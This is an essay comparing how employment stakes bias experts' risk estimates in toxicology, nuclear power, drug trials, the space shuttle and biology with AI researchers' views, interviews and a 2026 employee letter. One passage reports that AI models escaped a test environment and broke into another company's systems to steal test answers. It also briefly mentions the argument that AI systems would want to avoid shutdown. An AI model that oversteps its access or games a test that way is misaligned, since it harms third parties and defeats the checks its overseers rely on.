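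The name of a profession is a poor guide to how its identity affects people. "AI researcher" covers someone at a company where staff discuss catastrophe openly and someone at a company where raising it would be embarrassing. Asking them about their employer just before asking about extinction could raise the first person's estimate and lower the second's. The coin-toss experiment also measured honesty rather than belief, since the bankers who cheated knew how their coins had landed. At most, it shows that reminding people of their profession can change what they report.

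### How large an effect to expect among AI researchers

None of these studies measured beliefs about AI. Field's small experiment did concern AI risk, but it varied what people read rather than what they stood to gain. The sizes of the role effects can still be roughly compared with the survey results. If working for a developer lowered risk estimates by the same proportion that separated the two groups of student auditors, an industry researcher would say 5% where an otherwise identical academic would say 6.5%. People tend to round, so many of the academics would also write 5%. The equal medians for industry and academia in the 2023 survey of AI researchers are therefore compatible with a bias as large as the one in the auditor experiment.

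An effect the size of the auditors' would account for very little of the gap between AI researchers' median of 5% and safety leaders' median of 25%. The students in the lawsuit experiment differed by about 60% of the judge's award, and even a shift of that size would only raise 5% to 8%. If roles explain most of the gap, they must affect judgments of extinction risk far more strongly than judgments of company values or damages.

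Professional roles may affect AI researchers more than they affected the students, who held their roles for an hour or two and all read the same documents. AI researchers hold theirs for years, choose what to read and spend their days with people who share their view. Small shifts in judgment could also multiply along a chain of uncertain steps. But much of the gap in researchers' estimates could also come from people choosing jobs that fit their existing beliefs, which the experiments ruled out by assigning roles at random. A direct test would take machine learning researchers with similar starting beliefs, ask some to advise a developer and others a regulator, and compare their private estimates after they had all read the same evidence.

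## Risk judgments by experts with a stake in other technologies

Toxicologists, nuclear scientists and rocket engineers hold their roles for decades, unlike the students in the lawsuit and audit experiments. Researchers have recorded who employs these experts and how dangerous they think their technology is. Experts who work for the makers of a technology usually judge it safer than other experts do. This gap is often wider than any that surveys have found between AI researchers in companies and those in universities. Its causes differ by field. Only the space shuttle has a long enough record of outcomes to show which group was right.

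### Toxicologists and animal tests

Toxicologists test chemicals on rats and mice, then judge whether a chemical that causes tumours in the animals will also cause cancer in people. If they decide it will, its manufacturer may lose a product.

For *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, Lynn (1986) interviewed 136 American physicians and hygienists who specialised in workplace hazards. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. For *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996) put similar questions to 312 British toxicologists. The table shows the share of each group that accepted cancer in animals as good evidence of a danger to humans.

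| Who answered | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace health specialists, 1986 | 27% | 52% | 69% |
| US toxicologists, 1992 | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| British toxicologists, surveyed in 1994 | 30% | 39% | 35% |

The gap between industry and universities was 25 to 27 points in the American surveys and about 10 in the British one. The British survey had roughly 116 people in industry and 82 in universities, so its gap is only about 1.4 times the standard error and could be due to chance.

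The American toxicologists in industry were also inconsistent in a way that looks like motivated reasoning. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic report in *Intuitive Toxicology*, a short version of the 1992 paper, that these toxicologists had somewhat more faith than other experts in animal tests in general. But when a test had found evidence of cancer, they had less faith than others that the result applied to humans. British answers to the two questions showed a similar pattern.

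| British toxicologists | Animals' reactions reliably predict humans' | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 52% | 30% | −22 points |
| Government | 50% | 35% | −15 points |
| Universities | 37% | 39% | +2 points |

Greater knowledge of animal testing could explain much of this drop. Of all the British toxicologists, 86% thought that animal cancer studies overestimate human risk because very high doses can cause tumours by routes that don't operate at low ones. Industry toxicologists may have known more about this weakness, since they had more experience of testing, while academics worked more often with cells in dishes. Government toxicologists had no product to defend, yet their confidence also fell, by 15 points. If expertise alone explains their drop, a commercial stake would account for only the other 7 points of industry's 22-point drop,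 a difference too small to distinguish from chance in samples of this size.

Selection probably matters too, because people who worry less about hazards of every kind may be more willing to work for a chemical company. British academics were at least 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in six of 29 hazards. A commercial stake could explain the gap for workplace chemicals and medicines, but the six also included alcohol and suntanning, in which few of the toxicologists' employers had a stake.

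Lynn's interviews provide a rough limit on how much of the gap between industry and government scientists political outlook could explain. Industry scientists were more conservative than the others, and 80% of them believed that carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm, compared with 37% of government scientists. Among the people whose 1980 presidential vote Lynn recorded, 79% of Reagan voters and 50% of Carter voters believed in thresholds. So even if everyone in industry had voted for Reagan and everyone in government for Carter, their votes would account for only 29 points of the 43-point gap. A vote is a crude measure of outlook, but something else about the two workplaces, such as evidence or motive, probably contributed too.

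Very few of the industry scientists wanted environmental rules weakened, and 89% supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose, so their views did not simply follow their employers' interests.

A person's outlook also seems to affect their broad opinions more than their reading of particular data. Slovic and colleagues showed their respondents results from animal studies of an unnamed "Chemical B". Each toxicologist's average rating of the 29 hazards correlated at 0.42 with the belief that society has seen only the tip of the iceberg of chemical risk (about 18% of the variation in answers), but at only 0.14 with judging Chemical B a likely human carcinogen (about 2%). Respondents still disagreed widely about Chemical B, and only eight matched an expert panel's verdict on all four studies.

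The toxicology surveys are therefore consistent with a mixture of selection and learning, and possibly some motivated reasoning. Nobody surveyed these toxicologists before they took their jobs, so the contribution of each is unknown. Later events have not settled the matter either, because it is very hard to detect a chemical that causes a few extra cancers among millions of people.

### Nuclear waste and low doses of radiation

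In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) reported a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those in universities and in state and local government saw more danger in nuclear energy and waste than those who worked as business consultants, in private laboratories or for federal organisations. This held across fields. Profit explains the divide poorly, since federal employees own no shares in their agencies but also saw less danger. Their answers suggest that an organisation's mission can matter as much as its profits. The federal government had built the country's nuclear weapons and was responsible for much of the waste.

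*From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) measured one such divide by comparing 872 scientists at four US national laboratories with 865 scientifically trained members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group that had long criticised nuclear programmes. The answers date from 1994 or earlier, since *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment* (Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke, 1994) describes the same two samples. Respondents chose the relationship they thought most likely between small doses of radiation and cancer, and then the one they thought regulators should assume when setting safety standards.

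| Effect of small doses | Most likely: laboratories | Most likely: Union | For standards: laboratories | For standards: Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal below a threshold | 70% | 48% | 28% | 16% |
| In proportion to the dose | 12% | 21% | 43% | 36% |
| Disproportionately harmful | 3% | 10% | 17% | 36% |
| Don't know | 15% | 21% | 12% | 12% |

The laboratory scientists were 22 percentage points more likely than the Union's members to think that small doses of radiation do almost no harm. But this was also the most common answer among the Union's members, and only a tenth of them chose the most alarming model, which would have best suited the Union's campaigns about nuclear risk.

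Excluding those who answered "don't know", about half of each group wanted standards based on a more dangerous model than the one they thought likely. After Barke and colleagues controlled for values, age and field, a scientist's group did not help predict this shift. Scientists in opposed camps were about equally inclined to separate what they believed from what they thought a cautious regulator should assume. An AI researcher who is asked only for a p(doom) cannot give a separate, more cautious estimate for regulators to use, and may raise the p(doom) out of caution instead.

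Selection fits this case best, because people join a campaigning group when they already share its concerns. The groups also differed in training. Life scientists made up 29% of the Union's sample and 4% of the laboratories', and Barke and Jenkins-Smith had found that life scientists saw the most nuclear risk. Learning and peer influence may have widened the gap after people joined. A sceptic could also question the funding, since Sandia National Laboratories paid for the data and its staff were among those surveyed.

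Nobody has settled which group was closer to the truth. Barke and colleagues report that a National Academy of Sciences review concluded in 2005 that the evidence for harm in proportion to dose had grown stronger. If harm is proportional to dose, most of the laboratory scientists and nearly half of the Union's members had underestimated the risk. But ORISE, a US institute that studies the health of radiation workers, noted in 2026 that scientists were still debating whether the proportional model holds at very low doses. In *Radiobiological Hormesis, Methodological Value Judgments, and Metascience*, Shrader-Frechette (2001) observes that military and industrial scientists tend to accept that such doses do no harm.

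### Drug trials and their sponsors

Sponsors of drug trials can influence the evidence itself as well as the experts who read it. The best-known summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. It covered 75 papers that compared trials of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Manufacturer-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked. If 50% of independent trials favoured a product, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

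This ratio doesn't measure what anyone believed. A company may pay mainly for trials of products it has good reason to think will work, and its results would then be both more favourable and correct. The earlier cases involved selection of people, whereas this would be selection of trials. A sponsor can also bias a trial through the framing of the question, the design and conduct of the study, the analysis, selective reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions, according to the review team (reported in Medical Xpress, 2017).

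Of these, spin is the easiest to separate from the quality of the drug, because it is measured by comparing a study's results with what its authors concluded from them. The review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) found that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their results 0.83 times as often as other studies' conclusions did. If 90% of independent studies drew conclusions that matched their results, about 75% of sponsored ones would. The finding rests on only six papers, though, and the true ratio could plausibly be as high as 0.98.

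Motivated reasoning or strategic reporting fits the mismatch better than learning does. The favourable results themselves may owe more to sponsors' choices about what to test and publish than to any scientist's private bias. Lundh and colleagues also found that standard checks of trial quality could not account for the difference, so a study can follow accepted methods and still favour its sponsor. The review counted favourable results without assessing how many proved right, although later trials and years of use often show whether a particular drug works.

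AI companies similarly decide which safety tests to run on their models and which results to publish. A safety organisation makes the same kind of choice when it looks for situations where a model will behave badly.

### The space shuttle

In 1986 the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

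NASA flew the shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011, and lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of about one loss in 68 flights. Feynman collected the risk estimates after Challenger, and the engineers may have raised theirs with hindsight, so the 110 flights that followed are a fairer test.

| Chance of loss on each flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights | Chance of at least one loss in the 110 flights after Challenger |
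|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 67% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 1.1 million | About 1 in 900 |

The engineers' figure fits the record well, unlike the managers', even if we leave Challenger out. Two losses are too few to estimate the real risk precisely. It could have been anywhere from roughly 1 in 550 to 1 in 20 on an average flight, but even the low end is far above what the managers believed or said.

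Pay doesn't obviously distinguish the managers from the engineers, since both groups depended on the same programme. Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government of success and keep the shuttle funded, which would be strategic reporting. Or they may have sincerely believed it because they had failed to communicate with their own engineers. In that case the main problem was learning, because the people making the estimate were not the ones who had seen the faults. The managers would also fit MacKenzie's certainty trough, since they were committed to the technology but not directly involved in building it.

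Seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights, and some officials wrongly took the safe return of those flights as a sign that the damage was tolerable. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

Some engineers who worked closely with the hardware also gave low estimates. Feynman reported that engineers at the manufacturer of the shuttle's main engines put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. The manufacturer's engineers knew the engines at least as well, but their estimate was more than thirty times lower, as we would expect if a supplier's stake affected their judgment. We can't tell from the flight record whether they were wrong, because both shuttle losses had other causes, a failed booster seal on Challenger and damage from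 a piece of foam on Columbia.

### Biologists and their own experiments

Scientists sometimes warn about the risks of their own work. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms, because they feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. Several of them were leaders in the new methods and had much to gain from continuing. At a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, researchers agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, and the US government relaxed its own rules as experience accumulated.

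So at first, the people doing this work did not judge it safer than outsiders did, but many later came to think the early fears were exaggerated. Two of the four routes could explain the change. One is learning, since they had seen years of experiments without a known disaster. The other is their stakes, which had grown because the rules were slowing their research and some had started companies. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The absence of a disaster since then supports the later, calmer view, though the safety rules may have helped prevent one.

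Virologists' disagreements followed their stakes more closely. In 2011, researchers studying how dangerous viruses spread among people altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets. *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) recounts that the US paused funding for such work in 2014, and that the researchers running the experiments said critics overstated the chance of an escape and ignored recent improvements in biosecurity. The second complaint rests on expertise, because people who work in a laboratory know its safeguards better than outsiders do. But these researchers would also have lost grants and years of work if the critics had prevailed, so the dispute alone doesn't show how much of their judgment came from knowledge and how much from self-interest.

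The record so far can't show whether the virologists or their critics are right about the risk from this research. Suppose the critics put the chance that it causes a pandemic at 1% a year, and the virologists put it at 0.01%. Ten years without such a pandemic would have a 90% probability if the critics were right and a 99.9% probability if the virologists were. Someone who began by considering the two estimates equally likely would still give the critics' estimate about a 47.5% chance after those ten years.

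Nathan and Hyams also interviewed 15 researchers, about half of them in biotechnology and the rest in AI. When discussing possible threats to humanity, the interviewees often talked about a field next to their own. One who had seen safety norms develop for DNA synthesis was "amazed" that the related field of protein design had none. Seeing a problem in one field may have helped the interviewees recognise it in another. It is also easier to call for caution in someone else's field. The pattern is only suggestive with so few interviews, but it means that scientists' general willingness to talk about catastrophe may be a poor guide to how they judge their own projects.

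### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI shares the conditions that let experts' judgments align with their employers' interests in these fields. Private companies employ many of the experts and control much of the evidence. The harm is rare or has never happened, so experts get little feedback on their judgments. In that respect AI is closer to virology than to the shuttle program. If each model is more capable than the last, a run of safe models is weak evidence about the next one, and developers who are reassured by it risk repeating the shuttle managers' mistake.

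AI experts' answers follow a different pattern, however. In the American toxicology surveys, industry and university experts differed by at least 25 points on a basic question about danger. Among AI experts, Pew found a gap of only 8 points between companies and universities on whether AI will have a positive effect, and Grace and colleagues found no difference in the median estimate of extinction risk. Many AI developers also say publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe. In the older cases, no chemical company's leaders warned that its products might kill everyone while it continued to expand production.

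One reason may be that the stakes are less clear in AI. A manufacturer gains nothing when its toxicologists call a product carcinogenic, whereas a warning about AI may help to sell it. Toxicologists can also underestimate a chemical's risk without being exposed to it, and the shuttle's managers did not fly on it, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill AI developers too. That gives developers reason to want an accurate estimate, but also to avoid a frightening one.

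The older cases are good reason to discount an AI company's reassurance, particularly when it comes from managers or rests on tests the company chose. They are a weaker guide to how far to discount a warning from an AI safety organisation. The closest parallel is the Union of Concerned Scientists, but most of its members earned their living elsewhere, while staff at a safety organisation depend on the danger for both their salaries and their standing.

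## Interviews, public letters and changes of job or mind among AI researchers

In interviews, AI researchers readily attribute one another's views to pay, culture and reputation. Some say that worrying about AI running out of control is embarrassing at universities, and that managers at leading AI companies encourage staff to discuss it. If company pay simply lowered risk estimates, we would expect the opposite. It would also be hard to explain why more than a thousand company employees signed a warning in 2026, though stakes may still have subtler effects.

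### Who took part in the interviews

Four sets of interviews cover AI developers and safety specialists. Nathan and Hyams, at the University of Warwick, asked researchers in AI and biotechnology about catastrophic risks and how to govern them. Vael Gates interviewed machine learning researchers about advanced AI, and most of the transcripts are on the project's website, *Interviews*. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers about AI systems that could take over AI research. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, asked safety experts about AI risk.

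| Interviews | Participants | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Nathan and Hyams, published 2022 | 15 researchers, about half in AI | Contacts, recommendations, then a search to fill gaps |
| Gates, February and March 2022 | 97 machine learning researchers, about two-thirds in universities | 92 at random from submissions to two leading conferences, 5 by recommendation |
| McLean, March 2023 to February 2024 | 17 AI safety experts | For variety and seniority, among people who were easy to reach |
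| Field and colleagues, August and September 2025 | 25 researchers: 7 at leading AI companies, 4 who had left one, 9 in universities, 5 elsewhere | 182 invitations to authors of relevant papers, workshop participants and contacts |

Only Gates chose most participants at random, so only those percentages are much use for estimating views across the field, and they predate ChatGPT. The other three sets show which explanations researchers offer, but not how common each one is.

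The interviewers also had views. Krueger argued in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) that AI researchers dismiss the risk of extinction mainly for cultural and historical reasons. Three years later, he and his co-authors reported a cultural divide over AI that could improve itself. They may well be right, but an interviewer who expected the opposite might have asked different follow-up questions.

### Curiosity, pay and other people's incentives

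The Warwick interviews suggest that some researchers have no considered view of catastrophic risk, rather than a biased one. Nathan and Hyams describe an "engineering mindset", an interest in understanding things and making them work that overrides questions about consequences. One senior AI researcher said he would rather not think about policy at all because he found it "boring and distressing".

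Researchers who find catastrophic risk boring may give a low estimate because they have thought little about it, and would have no reason to resist a good argument. Those who find it distressing have a motive to avoid such arguments, but a survey would not show this difference if both groups answered 1%.

Interviewees saw money as the main influence on research. Several said that technical work pays best and so attracts the people most able to solve the political problems. One described people with technical skills and an interest in policy leaving Washington for higher salaries in California. If they are right, pay affects who studies the risk, whether or not it changes anyone's opinion of it.

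They were less critical of the incentives they worked under themselves. Most thought that academic incentives fitted well with good governance, since funders can refuse money to people who break the rules. One senior academic, who also had a role in the private sector, hesitated when the interviewer pressed him on how to make AI safer at the research stage, and then suggested regulating big technology companies.

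Many interviewees also described themselves as caring more about governance than their colleagues, who they said did not care about it. Nathan and Hyams suggest that scientists may care more than they admit to one another, or that the study may have attracted the few who do care. Gates's interviews lend some support to the first explanation. Of 41 people who said how, if at all, they would like their colleagues' attitudes to change, 18 wanted them to care more about ethics or safety. If researchers keep such wishes to themselves, each may think the field is less worried than it is.

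Gates also tested two arguments for catastrophic risk. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, with dangerous results, and the second was that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both. Academics were slightly more likely than industry researchers to accept both arguments, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The surveys also found that working in industry made little difference.

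Changing a researcher's beliefs seems to be easier than changing their work. Five or six months after the interviews, 42 of the 82 people who replied to a follow-up said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said they had done something new at work because of it. None of those 12 had expressed interest in safety research during the interview. These results are self-reported and have no comparison group, but they suggest that an hour of discussion can have more effect than the few minutes of reading in Field's experiment. They also suggest that finding the arguments interesting is not enough to move people into safety jobs.

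### What universities and AI companies reward

Researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues described strong social pressure in universities to be sceptical. A professor said that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, risked looking like a crackpot. A researcher at a leading AI company recalled that academics feared losing funding if they talked about it.

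Staff at the companies said they regularly discussed the same scenarios, with their leaders' encouragement. They gave two reasons for the difference. One was that company researchers had watched capabilities grow first-hand and seen earlier objections fail, which would mean they had learned from experience. The other was that "deep believers" often leave universities for the companies, which would be a selection effect. More sceptical participants added a third reason, that companies answer to investors and so gain by exaggerating what their systems can do.

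These accounts help to explain why AI differs from toxicology, where industry scientists were the ones who doubted the danger. Staff at an AI company can believe in very powerful AI without going against the company's interests, and that belief makes catastrophe easier to imagine. A professor who has taught for decades that machines are far from human intelligence has a reputation to lose if AI does become very powerful.

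The interviews measured expectations about AI research more than estimates of catastrophic risk. Still, 20 of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and the minority who expressed little concern were mostly academics.

The seven current company employees mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas the four former employees had mixed views. Doubters may have been more likely to leave, or people may have begun to doubt the idea once their salary and colleagues no longer depended on it. With only four former employees, the difference could easily be due to chance.

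### How the safety community forms its views

AI safety specialists describe group pressures of their own. When McLean asked 17 of them what mistakes their community had made, common answers included insularity, too little independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical argument. Some thought the community had made the race between AI companies worse by supporting the leading ones. McLean asked for criticism, but the answers closely resemble what outsiders say about the community.

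Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces that insularity to how the field grew. Researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside universities, which let them escape academia's faults but perhaps lose some of its strengths. A student can meet the arguments in a campus reading group, follow them on web forums, get career advice from people who accept them, and find a job or enter a prize competition in the same community. People who follow this path can end up with similar risk estimates even if everyone involved is sincere.

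The community does tolerate disagreement about how a catastrophe would happen. Of McLean's 17 participants, seven broadly accepted the standard story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. But all 17 already took the idea of existential risk at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews can't show what happens to a safety researcher who comes to think the risk is negligible. Finding out would require following people who leave the field and asking whether they changed their minds before they left.

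### Four researchers whose job or view changed

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Daniel Kokotajlo have made enough dated statements to set beside changes in their jobs or stakes.

| Person | Change of job or stake | View before | View after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Left Google in spring 2023 | March 2023: "not inconceivable" that AI wipes out humanity | December 2024: 10% to 20% within 30 years |
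| Bengio | Stayed at his university; founded a safety nonprofit in 2025 | Before 2023: did not treat the risk as pressing | 2023: 20% chance of catastrophe |
| LeCun | Left Meta in late 2025 to found an AI company | October 2024: called the threat "complete B.S." | 2026: still not worried |
| Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in April 2024, putting his equity at risk | Before joining in 2022: already studied AI risk | June 2024: 70%; 2026: about 80% |

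Hinton has said that he changed his mind in early 2023, while still at Google, when he came to think that digital minds might soon surpass human ones. He said he left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering how his words affected the company. When CBS asked him, in his last well-known remark as an employee, about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he called it "not inconceivable" and declined to go further, which fits that account. His job seems to have affected what he said more than what he believed, which would be strategic reporting.

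Hinton's probability estimates also deserve less weight than commentators often give them. He told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, became alarmed within months of ChatGPT's release, without changing employer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as putting the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20% in 2023. He had a stake in believing otherwise, because he was calling his life's work dangerous. He has since said that he had earlier looked away from the arguments partly because he wanted to feel good about that work, a rare case of a scientist diagnosing motivated reasoning in himself. His nonprofit gave him a professional stake in the danger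 only two years after he changed his mind, so that stake can't explain the change.

LeCun remained unworried after he stopped receiving a salary from Meta, which counts against the idea that the salary kept him calm. But he still has other stakes. His new company is a bet that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that belief is also one of his main reasons for dismissing warnings about them. He also still has a decade of scornful public statements to defend, despite having left Meta.

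Kokotajlo's case mostly reflects selection, since he studied AI risk before OpenAI hired him and remained worried after he left. He had risked his equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, but OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would not take back former employees' vested shares. His readiness to lose the money is good evidence that he was sincere, but little evidence about whether his forecasts are accurate. In July 2026, after company employees published their joint letter, he became substantially more hopeful about how people would handle AI. He could have dismissed the letter as publicity if he had been protecting an identity as someone who predicts catastrophe.

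Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had similar training, shared the Turing Award and saw the same public breakthroughs, yet LeCun came to a very different view of catastrophic risk from the other two. Expertise therefore can't explain their disagreement. Working for a large technology company can't explain it either, because Hinton grew alarmed while working for one.

These cases are a poor guide to how often a job changes a belief. They are famous partly because they make good stories. Engineers don't give interviews about leaving an AI company and becoming less worried, or about keeping the same 5% estimate of catastrophic risk through three employers. The dates are also uncertain, because people announce a change of mind some time after it happens and may later remember it as more sudden or more principled than it was. A fair study would include everyone who left certain companies in a given year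 and compare their estimates before and after leaving with those of colleagues who stayed.

### The July 2026 employee letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The list of signatories copied that day by akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 by August 2.

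The signers included Dario Amodei, several of his Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. If equity reliably stopped people from seeing danger, these people would have been the least likely to sign.

The employees who signed the open letter were still a small minority of the staff at their labs. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi relays a count from the first evening, which took its staff numbers from LinkedIn.

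| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The true share for Google DeepMind is probably lower, because the 199 include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. Overall, about 96% of staff had not signed. More time would not have changed that figure much, since the list grew by only about 17% between the first day's copy and August 2. Staff who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid, never seen the letter, or disliked open letters, so the count can't replace a survey of their views.

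Signing also committed people to very little. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the statement didn't ask any company to slow down, and quotes the policy specialist Peter Wildeford, who said the signers he knew did not want a pause. The Decoder points out that the signers disagreed with one another. One Anthropic employee wrote beside his signature that the current pace was not yet dangerous, while an OpenAI employee thought survival depended on slowing down.

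The letter's wording may have hidden how worried some signers were. According to thezvi, who supports the letter, it was deliberately vague about existential threats, which helped attract signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, criticized the letter for "softpedaling". Jacob Coxon signed it less than two months before he resigned from Anthropic with his much starker warning. When hundreds of people must agree on a public letter, the most worried signers will often be more alarmed than its wording suggests.

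### Why company employees signed

One possible reason is that the people closest to the newest models may have seen something alarming that outsiders have not. Several signers described their own experience. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that he had written his own code a year earlier, but now gave instructions to Claude, which ran experiments for him. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years testing AI capabilities at Google, called the recent pace a shock.

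But outsiders could see much of the same evidence. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. Private knowledge also doesn't explain why the share of signers at Anthropic was three times that at OpenAI. If alarming experiences inside a company were the main cause, OpenAI's staff should have been at least as willing to sign that week.

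Recruitment explains the difference better. Anthropic's founders were already worried about AI, and the company attracts people who share that worry. Many prominent signers at all the companies worked on safety. But recruitment can't fully explain the difference, because the list also included recruiters, salespeople and engineers who train new models. Anthropic's employees also had their chief executive's example to follow, and counting signatures can't separate the effect of hiring from that of leadership.

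Moral self-image may have played a part. People who fear a technology and build it every day are in an uncomfortable position, and signing a letter lets them feel they are acting responsibly without resigning. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. The wish to relieve that discomfort can explain why someone signs, but it doesn't easily explain the fear, because people who think their work is harmless don't feel the discomfort in the first place.

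The remaining explanation is commercial. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI helped shape the letter's language. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their employers, so their signatures are much weaker evidence than a warning that an employer tried to suppress.

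Critics make the charge of commercial motive most directly against company leaders. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Critics could also point out that Anthropic did not sign an open letter in July supporting open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Willison notes that Amodei responded by warning about misuse of such models and saying that Anthropic had never advocated banning them.

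Amodei's plan could both help and hurt Anthropic. Compulsory testing would help it, because testing costs small companies proportionally more than large ones. A waiting period would mainly restrict whoever has the strongest model and let rivals catch up. The charge also fits employees less well than executives. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" and said he firmly opposed regulatory capture. Still, some employees may have signed more readily because the request didn't threaten their jobs or shares.

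Recruitment and alarming public events explain most of the evidence from the letter, including the differences between companies. Commercial interests help explain why the companies allowed and even welcomed it. The letter is still evidence against the theory that having a stake in AI simply lowers developers' estimates of risk, but it is weak evidence because signers risked little.

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

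Private knowledge is a stronger explanation here, because only insiders could use the models. Employees who doubt a product their company has spent heavily to build also seem to be speaking against their own interest, though less so if the company can profit from the model without selling it. In the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable research systems to themselves, and competitive advantage was the reason they gave most often. The report also gives no proportion for the "many" employees who had doubts, so they could have been a tenth of the staff or most of it.

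### Worried people who keep building

Some critics of AI companies accept that the staff's fears are sincere but accuse them of finding excuses to keep building AI. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and criticised it for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

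The organisers have a stake in the danger, but not all the signers shared that stake. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. A group this mixed is unlikely to have had a single self-interested motive, and its members may have had quite different objections in mind.

Researchers who build AI despite fearing catastrophe usually defend their work by arguing that somebody will develop the technology anyway, so it is better for careful people to lead. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25% if a careless company leads and 20% if a careful one does. A careful company that enters the race with an even chance of leading reduces the risk to 22.5%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry, adding three percentage points to the risk whoever leads, the total becomes 25.5%, slightly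 higher than the 25% if it had stayed out.

The decision to build therefore depends on how much one's own company speeds up the race. Nobody can measure that effect, and the company's employees have strong reasons to think it is small. Their estimates of catastrophic risk could be high, honest and even accurate, while their stakes distorted their judgment of whether they were adding to that risk. A survey that asks only for a p(doom) would not detect this distortion.

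The letter's argument that no company can realistically slow down alone is convenient in the same way, because everyone who believes it can carry on. It may still be true, since a company that stopped might lose its place to a less careful rival. One way to check for bias would be to ask employees whether they accept the same defence from a competitor they distrust. Someone who accepts it from Anthropic but not from Meta, or the other way round, would need to show that one company is more careful than the other.

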